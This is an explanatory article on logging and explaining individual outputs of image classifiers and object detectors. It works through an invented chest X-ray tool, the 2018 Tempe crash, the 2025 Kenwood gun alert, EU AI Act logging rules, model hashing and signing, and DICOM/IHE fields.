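# Explaining and logging individual decisions of image classifiers and object detectors

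## What a decision record is, and how classifiers and detectors decide

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, such as "nodule present" for a chest X-ray. An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in a picture and gives each box a label and a score. Most of today's classifiers and detectors are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled examples. Since no programmer wrote the rules, nobody can find the reason for a particular output in the code. The output alone also doesn't show how often such outputs are right, which version of the program produced it, or how well that version did in tests.

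A decision record is the stored data about one output of an image classifier or object detector: the input, the output, a confidence value, an explanation, the model version, the test evidence and what people did with the result. It lets someone who was not there check the decision later, for example after a complaint or an accident.

### The record of one decision

In an invented example, a hospital runs version 2.3.1 of a chest X-ray tool that looks for nodules, small round spots in the lung that may be harmless or early cancer. For one image, the tool's classifier gives "nodule present" a score of 0.93, and its detector draws one box with a score of 0.88. A plain log would hold the image, the label, the box and the two scores. The table shows the fuller record for this example, with the four added parts marked.

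| Part of the record | Content for the invented X-ray |
|---|---|
| Input | Identifier of the image, time of the analysis |
| Output | "Nodule present", raw score 0.93; one box, raw score 0.88; threshold for reporting, 0.50 |
| Confidence (added) | Next to each raw score, a calibrated value: the share of outputs with such a score that prove correct |
| Explanation (added) | One map of the image regions that mattered for the label, another for the box, with the method and its settings |
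| Model version (added) | "2.3.1", plus an identifier that changes whenever the weights change |
| Test evidence (added) | Performance figures for version 2.3.1, with the test data, metric, threshold, date and tester |
| Human action | Whether the radiologist accepted, changed or rejected the result |

The threshold belongs in the record because the scores alone do not determine the outcome. With a threshold of 0.95, the same model would have reported nothing for the same image. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a model that can answer yes, no or "to be decided". Its record of each prediction includes the threshold because a reviewer has to reconstruct the policy in force as well as the score. There is no agreed format for decision records. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) counts more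 than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions and finds none complete, though the paper is proposing its own.

A decision record covers a single decision, unlike documents that describe a whole model. The best known of those documents is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a one- to two-page companion to a trained model. A card names the developer, the date and version, the intended uses, the metrics and decision thresholds, the evaluation data, and the results for different groups of people. The card for the X-ray tool would be the same for every patient. It could give the share of nodules that version 2.3.1 found in a test, but it would have no information about the image that received the 0.93. The record can cite the card as part of its test evidence, but neither can replace the other.

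Guidelines for medical AI recommend both documenting a model and logging its predictions. In *FUTURE-AI*, Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues (2021) recommended a "model passport" that accompanies an imaging model throughout its life, and a separate tool that records the model's predictions in clinical use. A later international guideline of the same name, developed by 117 experts from 50 countries (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2023), also treats the two separately. It rates documentation as highly recommended even for research prototypes, but gives logging of predictions and clinical decisions that rating only for tools on their way into practice.

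Whether a record is good enough is a separate question from which fields it has. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain why the result stands, see how far to rely on it, work it out again (or see exactly why that is impossible) and challenge it. What the record states must also be true. Brandes applies this test to something narrower, the step at which a person, a body or a rule settles a disputed claim, which in the X-ray case would be the radiologist's sign-off. The test can be extended to the model's output with little difficulty. It does not require the decision to be right, since a record can truthfully state that version 2.3.1 gave 0.93 to a patient who had no nodule.

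Storing everything is not a solution either. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) recommend recording both a system's design and its daily operation, so that a reviewer can examine single decisions and the process around them. But they warn that indiscriminate recording creates privacy risks and can make useful information hard to find. They would keep information that is relevant to the likely reviewer, accurate, proportionate and understandable to that person. Deciding what meets this standard for an image model requires some knowledge of how the model turns pixels into a score.

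### From pixels to a score

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour picture). The network passes this grid through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. The last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each possible label. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and a larger one means more support for its label.

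A function called softmax turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

p(label) = e^(logit of that label) / sum of e^(logit) over all labels

Suppose the X-ray tool computes a logit of 3.1 for "nodule present" and 0.5 for "no nodule" (both invented). Then e^3.1 is about 22.20 and e^0.5 is about 1.65, which sum to 23.85. "Nodule present" therefore gets 22.20 / 23.85, or about 0.93, and "no nodule" gets the remaining 0.07.

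The 0.93 should be interpreted with care. It depends only on the difference between the logits, here 2.6, so logits of 13.1 and 10.5 would give the same score. If a different training run had produced logits twice as large, 6.2 and 1.0, the label would stay the same but the score would rise to 0.99. The formula doesn't tie either score to how often the model is right, so the record needs a calibrated value next to the raw score. Softmax also makes the scores for the available labels add up to 1, so a knee X-ray fed to the tool by mistake would still receive two scores, and one of them might be high.

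Tools that look for several findings usually score each label separately, since a patient can have both a nodule and fluid in the chest. They apply the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), to each logit, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. With two labels, softmax gives the same result as a sigmoid applied to the difference between the logits.

### From pixels to boxes

A detector has to identify and locate objects whose number is not known in advance. Most detectors produce far more boxes than there are objects, then discard nearly all of them. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps in a family of detectors that includes Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, two standard designs.

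First, a network of the kind used in classifiers computes visual features from the pixels. The detector then lays a dense grid of boxes of different sizes and shapes over the image. Faster R-CNN rates how likely each box is to contain any object and keeps the best as proposals, 1,000 for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. RetinaNet skips this selection and treats all 163,206 boxes for such an image as proposals. Next, one component shifts the borders of each proposal to fit the object more tightly, while another scores the proposal for every class and for "background". A proposal becomes a detection if its score for some class exceeds a minimum.

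Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. For each class, it goes through the boxes from highest to lowest score and deletes any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. For example, a box from corner (10,10) to corner (50,50) and another from (20,10) to (60,50) each measure 40 by 40, an area of 1,600. They share a strip 30 wide and 40 high, an area of 1,200, and together they cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000. Their IoU is therefore 1,200 / 2,000 = 0.6. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

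In the X-ray case, suppose three candidates reach the last steps (invented again), with a minimum score of 0.50 and the usual NMS limit of 0.5:

| Candidate | Box | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10,10) to (50,50) | 0.88 | Reported |
| B | (20,10) to (60,50) | 0.71 | Deleted: IoU of 0.6 with A |
| C | (120,30) to (150,60), other lung | 0.42 | Dropped: below 0.50 |

IoU is also used to judge whether a reported box is correct in a test. Under the common rule, a box is correct if it has the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a box that a human annotator drew. If a radiologist had outlined the nodule exactly where B lies, box A would pass at 0.5 but fail at a stricter threshold of 0.75. A detector's performance figure is therefore hard to interpret without its IoU threshold.

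Some newer designs, including YOLO26, the earlier YOLOv10 and the DETR family, have no NMS step because they are trained to produce a single box per object. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company that develops YOLO26, states that most detectors built on convolutional networks still depend on NMS. YOLO26 also keeps an optional second branch that proposes many boxes, for users who put accuracy first, so a reviewer may not be able to tell from the model's name which procedure produced a box.

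If candidate C was a real nodule, the tool missed it, and the output contains no box or score for it and nothing to explain. The record shows one nodule and looks complete. A low score is one possible cause, but Miller and colleagues describe others. There may be no proposal covering the object, or the border adjustment may pull a good box away from it. The classifying component may mistake the object for background or another class. A badly placed box with a higher score may also suppress a well-placed one during NMS. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs the proposals, the adjusted boxes and all the class scores. A hospital can recompute these values if it keeps the image and the exact model, but not from the final boxes alone. Guessing from the final output can mislead, because errors that looked like poor placement in Miller and colleagues' analysis mostly came from the classifying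 component.

The scores of the boxes that did appear also give little warning of a miss. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested this on a driving dataset with a detector that works on laser scans. In 918 of 6,019 test frames, the detector had missed at least one road user or placed its box too far off. They measured how well various signals separate these frames from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector's highest score in each frame reached only 0.436, worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes produce both more misses and more high scores. A separate monitor that followed the network's internal activity over four frames reached 0.704, but to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also raised an alarm on 76% of the frames without one. These figures will not transfer to chest X-rays, but the underlying problem will, since only a box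 that exists can have a score. A log should therefore have an entry for every image the tool processed, including those with no boxes, and low-scoring candidates such as C are worth keeping where storage allows.

### What an explanation claims

Neither a score nor a box gives the reason for a decision. A box shows where the detector located the object, but not which pixels led to that result. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) found cases where detectors relied on things outside the box, such as a tap that helped to locate a sink.

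The usual way to look for the reason for a decision is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has decided. For images this is mostly a saliency map, which gives each pixel or region a number for its importance to one output and shows the numbers as colours over the image. A map for a classifier needs to explain a single class score, while a map for a detector needs to explain both the label and the position of a box, which is one of many proposals that shift when anything in the image changes.

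A saliency map is a claim about the model, and it may be false. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration distinguish several properties that are easy to confuse. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well the explanation matches what the model used. Accuracy is how often the model gets its task right, and is a property of the model alone. Plausibility is how well the map agrees with what an expert would point to. Usefulness is whether people do a stated task better with the explanation than without it.

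Suppose, in a variation on the X-ray case, that a later scan proves the patient has no nodule, so the 0.93 was wrong. The model had learned to react to a metal letter that technicians lay beside the patient to mark left and right, because in its training data that style of letter came mostly from a cancer clinic. Covering the letter lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.30, while covering the suspicious spot lowers it only to 0.91 (all numbers are invented). A saliency map that highlights the letter has high fidelity, even though the decision it explains is wrong. A map that highlights the spot would look far more sensible to a radiologist but would misrepresent what the model did. Lago and colleagues give a similar example of a classifier that uses information in the background of the image to separate sick from healthy patients. A map that highlights this background scores low on plausibility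 but can be entirely faithful.

A faithful map of this kind could help a developer, who would learn that the training data need repair. Its value to the radiologist is less clear. She might see the bright letter and distrust the result, ignore the map, or lose time over it. Lago and colleagues hold that only studies in which medical professionals work with the explanations can establish whether they are useful. They would run these studies last, on methods that have already passed the checks that need no human readers.

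## What two incidents and the law require of the record

People usually open a decision record because something has gone wrong or because they doubt a result, so it needs fields that answer their questions. An accident investigator wants to know what the software detected and when. Someone the police stopped because of an alert wants to know who checked it. Public evidence from two incidents in the United States, a fatal crash in 2018 and a false gun alert in 2025, shows which recorded facts answered such questions and which were missing. European Union law adds requirements, but it lists few fields.

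### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An automated driving system controlled the car, a modified Volvo, while a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from data the system had recorded.

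The table below condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The labels came from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An investigator would read a camera-based detector's log the same way.

| Seconds before impact | Label in the log | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
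| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Standing still after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
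| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It never labelled the woman as a pedestrian.

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal typical of objects with its label. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

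These rules explain the right-hand column. When the label changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, the software stopped using the earlier tracking history and predicted that the bicycle would stay still. A tenth of a second later it had a little history under the new label, and it predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction had her crossing in front of the car, although the system had been tracking her as she crossed. At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

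The recorded data also show why the car did not brake hard at that point. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. It therefore needed 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, but it had only 1.2 seconds left. Its designers had programmed it to hold back braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because they worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. After that second, the system still could not avoid the crash within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

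This sequence let investigators distinguish between causes that would have looked the same from the roadside. The system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and had reported no sensor failure, but the labelling failed, as did the way the prediction software used the labels. Video alone would have suggested a different cause, because she appears in the forward recordings only about two seconds before impact. The NTSB's investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. A log with only the last output would also have misled them, because "bicycle, in the car's lane" looks nearly correct. For a detector that works on video, the record therefore has to cover the whole sequence of outputs, with an identifier that links outputs for the same object.

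Investigators did not need a saliency map for any of this. The published table has no scores, so it does not show whether "vehicle" beat "pedestrian" narrowly or by a wide margin. To learn why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, a developer would need those scores and perhaps an explanation as well. But a saliency map, which shows what the classifier reacted to, would not have revealed the discarded tracking history, because that flaw was in the code around the classifier.

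The software version also mattered. The car ran version 2018.071.3pl, as did the rest of the company's Volvo test cars, so the flaw affected all of them. After the crash, the company changed the software to keep the tracking history when a label changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross between crosswalks. It also removed the one-second delay. It then simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, using the woman's recorded positions. According to the company, the newer software would have recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This result deserves some caution because the company was testing its own repair. The comparison required both the recorded positions and a clear distinction between the two versions.

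The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The evidence came mainly from a camera that faced her. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her last long glance down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds, most of the period in the table. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed the company for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works.

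A log also has to be accurate, and investigators could only partly check this one. They relied on the company for a playback of the sensor data. They could, however, compare the system's log of the car's movements with data from separate recording modules that Volvo had built into the car, and the two agreed.

### The Kenwood gun alert of 2025

On 20 October 2025, a gun detector flagged a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as possibly carrying a weapon. The student, Taki Allen, was holding a bag of crisps. The detector, made by the company Omnilert, searches images from the school system's 9,500 cameras for people and the objects around them, and sends possible guns to staff. Staff recognised the mistake within minutes, yet police officers still came and drew their guns. The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, published this timeline from school officials:

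| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | School safety staff and a state school-safety official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive, after a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The human check had worked, but the principal did not know about it. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the notification had gone to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation arrived as a separate text message, which someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook. According to the inspector general's report, the principal noticed it only after police said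 they had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that the school system review how many people receive each alert.

An ordinary log of the detector's outputs would have contained the 7:04 alert but nothing about the next two minutes. A fuller log might have included the cancellation as a separate entry. Neither would have helped the principal, who needed to see the cancellation on the alert itself. According to school officials, by 7:23 the police were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. That description did not mention that software had produced the claim or that people had rejected it.

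On 17 November 2026, Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, summarises their complaint in *Omnilert Litigation*. The students allege that Omnilert's human reviewers missed the error before forwarding the alert. They also allege that, more than ten minutes after the cancellation, the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. Officers then allegedly ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, although the sequence fits school officials' timeline.

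If the allegation about the screenshot is correct, better training alone would not solve the problem, because a screenshot keeps showing what was on the screen when someone took it. The same could happen with the invented X-ray. A radiologist rejects the finding at 10:05, but a colleague has already sent a surgeon the image with its box, and the surgeon still sees a nodule. The record therefore needs a current status with a time, and every copy needs an identifier that lets the next reader look up that status. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law similarly asks for systems that automatically log cancellations where dispatchers can see them, dispatchers who check an alert's status before sending officers, and a notice to those officers when a call began with an AI alert.

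An explanation of the detection might have helped with a different dispute, over what triggered the alert. The inspector general concluded that it was the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, not the bag. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun. Someone with the stored frame and the same version of the detector could test both accounts by running the detector again with the bag covered, and then with only the hand covered. The Baltimore Banner's report mentions no such test, so both accounts may be reasonable guesses. Even a reliable answer would have come too late to stop the police, but it would tell the developer what to repair.

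The inspector general also found that the system "did not show any bias", because the software does not consider race or gender and only looks at a moving object. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that bias played a part. The inspector general's reasoning does not establish the finding, because skin and clothing are in the pixels, and a detector can make more mistakes with some groups of people even if nobody gave it a category for race. Checking for this would require comparing the outcomes of many alerts. The school system has received thousands since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. The record would therefore need the result of the human review for every alert, including the many that staff dismissed without consequences. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have alerted the police about white students, and nobody can determine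 that from data about the model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Both incidents happened in the United States. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 sets logging rules for providers and deployers of AI systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The maker of the X-ray tool would be the provider and the hospital the deployer.

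The logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists uses such as remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by comparing features such as their faces with a database. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, including the medical devices law, so the X-ray tool would normally be high-risk under Annex I.

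Article 12 is the central rule. Its text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people to recognise when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and to monitor it in use. For most systems the article goes no further and leaves the choice of fields open. Only for remote biometric identification does it set a minimum:

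- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item is relevant to what happened at Kenwood, but it covers only who checked a result, not the verdict or the time of the check. Without those, a reader could not tell a confirmed match from a cancelled one. The third item requires the system to keep the input only when it finds a match, so a search that wrongly fails to recognise someone can leave no image behind, just as a detector leaves no box for a nodule it misses. The list also omits the model version, the score and the threshold. A provider might well log a version identifier under the article's general terms, since it would be the simplest way to show a substantial modification, but the article does not explicitly require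 one.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 also requires providers to keep the logs under their control, as datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* explains. The words "under their control" matter when a hospital sends its images to a supplier's server, because the supplier may hold most of the log.

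Six months is short compared with the time that passed before the report and the lawsuit in the two incidents. The NTSB adopted its report 20 months after the Tempe crash, and the Kenwood students sued almost 13 months after the alert. In both cases people knew at once that something serious had happened and had reason to save the data. A missed nodule may come to light only when a patient falls ill years later, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could have nothing left to examine. The article's phrase about a suitable period could justify keeping logs much longer, though this would mean storing more data about patients.

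None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A hospital that bought the X-ray tool in 2027 and never received a significant update might therefore remain outside these rules for years.

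### The right to an explanation

The AI Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation. In the July 2026 wording in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover Annex III systems for critical infrastructure or cases where EU law already provides the same right.

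A patient could not use this right against an X-ray tool that is high-risk only as a medical device, because such a tool falls under Annex I. Someone whom a border authority turned away after a mistaken face match is more likely to use it. That person would need to know what the system reported, who confirmed it and how much weight it had in the decision. The output and human-action fields of a decision record can supply all of this. The article does not require an account of which pixels produced the match. BEUC, the European consumer federation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Even by that standard, the two photographs that the system matched would probably help more than a saliency map, because the person could point out that they show different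 people.

The starting date of this right is less clear. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a consumer manual on the website of Austria's social ministry, gives 2 August 2026, and the later amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. But the amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the right exists only for high-risk systems. Read literally, the exemption for older systems also covers Article 86, because it refers to the whole Act. A person who demanded an explanation today might have a right that no deployer yet has to honour, and a court may have to settle the question.

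Articles 12, 19, 26 and 86 do not require a saliency map or a calibrated score. An organisation could comply with all four and still not know how often outputs with a score of 0.93 are correct.

### Two standards in preparation

Technical standards are meant to turn Article 12 into requirements that engineers can implement. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, covers logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is its European counterpart. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical basis. The European standards refer to such work, adapt it to the AI Act and add an annex that links their clauses to the law. That link creates a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume a provider who follows the standard has met the corresponding legal requirement.

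Neither standard was final on 5 June 2026, when Smith wrote. ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft, awaiting a last vote before publication. The European draft was at the earlier enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The European Union gave the slow preparation of standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. An organisation that designs a log before the standards are final has to choose its own fields and should expect to revise them.

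### From questions to fields

The incidents are a better guide to that choice than the law, because they show which facts people looked for. The table also includes calibrated confidence, test evidence and explanations. The law does not require these, but they answer questions a reviewer could reasonably ask.

| Question | Who asks it | Field that answers it | Ground for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
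| What did the model receive? | Accident investigator | The input, or a lasting link to it, with the time | The simulated rerun after Tempe; Article 12, for biometric matches |
| What did it report, and how did that change? | Accident investigator | Every label, box and raw score in order, including images without a box | The changing labels at Tempe |
| What did the rest of the system do with the output? | Investigator, developer | Thresholds, tracking rules and the action that followed | The lost history and delayed braking at Tempe |
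| Which software was it, and who else uses it? | Investigator, other users | Model identifier and software version | The shared version at Tempe |
| Who checked the output, when, and with what verdict? | Investigator, court | Reviewer, time and verdict | Kenwood; Article 12 covers only the reviewer's identity |
| Is this result still valid? | Dispatcher, police officer, surgeon | Current status, which readers can look up from any copy | The cancelled alert at Kenwood |
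| Did a person or a program make this claim? | Whoever has to act on it | A label that marks the result as the output of a model | The call to the police at Kenwood |
| What part did the system play in the decision about me? | Person affected | Output, human decision and the main reasons for it | Article 86 |
| Does the system make more mistakes with some groups? | Inspector, civil rights body | Review result for every output, including dismissed ones | The dispute about bias at Kenwood |
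| How often are outputs like this one correct? | Reviewer, radiologist | Calibrated confidence | Not in the four articles |
| How well did this version do in tests? | Buyer, regulator | Test data, metric, threshold, date and tester | Not in the four articles |
| Which part of the image led to the output? | Developer, parties to a dispute | Explanation, with its method and settings | Hand or bag at Kenwood; not in the four articles |

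## Recording which model decided and how it was tested

A reviewer can connect an output to test results only if both came from exactly the same model. After the Tempe crash, the version string 2018.071.3pl was enough to establish this because the company that wrote the software still had that version and could compare a later one with it. But a hospital usually buys its X-ray tool from a supplier, sees "2.3.1" on the screen, and cannot easily check which files that number refers to.

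### The parts that affect an output

The weights are the largest part of a model, but other parts also affect its output. The changes in this table, all invented, leave the X-ray tool's weights unchanged.

| Part | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing, the steps that prepare an image for the network | A new routine for shrinking images blurs fine detail | The network receives different numbers, so any score can shift |
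| Label list | Someone swaps the order of the two labels | The 0.93 appears next to "no nodule" |
| Reporting threshold | From 0.50 to 0.40 | The tool also reports candidate C, with its score of 0.42 |
| Limit for removing duplicate boxes (NMS) | From 0.5 to 0.7 | Candidate B, whose IoU with A is 0.6, survives, and the tool reports two nodules in place of one |
| Calibrator, the function that turns a raw score into a calibrated confidence | The supplier refits it on newer patients | The raw score stays at 0.93, but the calibrated value next to it changes |
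| Software libraries and hardware | A new graphics processor | Scores may differ in their last digits |

The last row is the least obvious. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change a sum. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 from left to right, but 0.6 if the computer adds 0.2 and 0.3 first. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces, and two types of processor may combine the pieces in different orders. The differences are normally harmless, but a score almost exactly on the threshold can fall on either side of it. Someone who reruns an old image on new hardware should therefore expect the scores to match only within a small tolerance.

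### Turning the parts into one identifier

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a value of fixed length, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 value.

To get a model identifier for the X-ray tool, the supplier saves every part in the table as a file. The thresholds and the NMS limit go into a settings file, and a text file lists the libraries and the hardware. A program hashes each file, writes the file names and hashes into a list (a manifest), and hashes that list to produce the model identifier.

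Suppose a hospital administrator lowers the reporting threshold to 0.40. The hash of the settings file changes, which changes the list and therefore the identifier, but the screen still shows "2.3.1". The supplier should keep the list as well as the identifier, because the identifier alone shows only that something changed. By comparing the old and new lists, a reviewer can see that the settings file changed and the weights did not.

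If the hash includes the hardware, two hospitals with the same files but different processors will get different identifiers, which makes it harder to pool their results. An organisation can instead hash only the files that define the model and software, and store the hardware details in a separate field of each decision record.

The program should compute the identifier from the files it loads when it starts, because a value typed into a configuration page may be out of date after the next update. If the tool runs on the supplier's server, the hospital cannot compute the identifier itself. It has to ask the supplier to return it with every result and trust that it is correct.

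### What a signature adds

Matching hashes show that two sets of files are identical, but not where they came from. An intruder who replaces both the model and the published hash would go unnoticed. A digital signature makes this much harder because the publisher signs with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the signature with the corresponding public key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signature file lists all the files in a model with their hashes, and one signature covers the whole list. If anyone replaces the weights or a configuration file, the check fails. The signature file is separate from the model, so the publisher does not have to repackage anything. Publishers can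 sign with their company's certificates, a self-signed certificate, a bare key or the Sigstore service.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how a publisher can use Sigstore to sign models without having to protect a permanent key. The training software proves its identity, or its developer's, and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, which the publisher can search for models that an insider has released in its name without permission. Users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires, which matters if a decision is disputed years later.

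A self-signed certificate shows that the holder of a certain key signed the model, but a hospital needs some other way to learn who that is. No signature shows that a model is accurate or that it was running when a particular X-ray arrived. To show which model was running, the tool has to check the signature each time it loads the model and record the result in the decision records, next to the model's identifier. As of June 2025, the format also did not carry test evidence. Maruseac and colleagues wrote that support for custom fields was still to come, and that their group hoped to add details such as training data sources, model version and hardware.

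### How DICOM and IHE identify the algorithm

Hospitals can already record some of this information in DICOM, the standard they use to store and exchange medical images. DICOM also defines structured reports, which are trees of entries that each pair a coded concept with a value, such as "Finding" with "Nodule". DICOM's *TID 4019 Algorithm Identification* (2026) lists the entries that identify an algorithm. The name and version are mandatory, while the manufacturer, the parameters and the family of algorithm are optional. The version is free text, so it can be a number such as "2.3.1" or a hash. The parameters are also free text, and a supplier can use them to record the threshold and the NMS limit but does not have to.

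Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) is an organisation that specifies how hospital systems should use such standards together. Under IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022), software that stores an AI result must record the manufacturer, model name, software version and "Device UID" of each algorithm that contributed. The Device UID resembles a serial number, and IHE considers a new one appropriate each time the algorithm is updated. This makes it close to a model identifier, although someone has to assign it. The specification is a "trial implementation", meant for testing before it becomes final, and IHE's overview page, *AI Results*, still lists it as one.

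The specification includes an example record for a chest X-ray. The table shows the record's main entries and what the invented tool could enter in the same fields.

| Entry | IHE's example | Invented X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| System that packaged the result | AI Portal Platform, by Aperture Labs | The hospital's AI platform |
| Algorithm | PneumoScan, by Acme Algorithmics | The X-ray tool, with its supplier |
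| Version | 3.1.202006 | 2.3.1 |
| Device UID | 1.2.8.7.6.5.78765234 | A new value after every update |
| Parameters | None | Reporting threshold 0.50; NMS limit 0.5 |
| Finding | Embolism, right upper lobe | Nodule |
| Source image | Link to the stored X-ray | Link to the stored X-ray |
| Visual explanation | Link to a stored saliency map | Link to a stored saliency map |

The first two rows name different companies because hospitals often run algorithms from several makers on one platform. An investigator who read only the manufacturer at the top of the file would contact the wrong company.

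DICOM can also store the detector's box as a closed line whose last point repeats the first, so box A becomes (10,10), (50,10), (50,50), (10,50), (10,10). Another entry can mark the line as a rough boundary around the nodule rather than its exact outline.

IHE's examples contain slips that show the weakness of writing version details by hand. In an example for a chest CT scan, the finding that pneumonia is absent comes from version 3.1.202008 of PneumoScan CT, but the file with its saliency map lists version 3.1.202006. If both numbers were right, the map would come from a different version than the finding. The examples also give two algorithms from different manufacturers the same Device UID. These values are made up, and someone probably copied them from table to table. In a real archive, however, an investigator could not tell a copying error from a true mismatch unless the software had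 recorded hashes that it computed itself.

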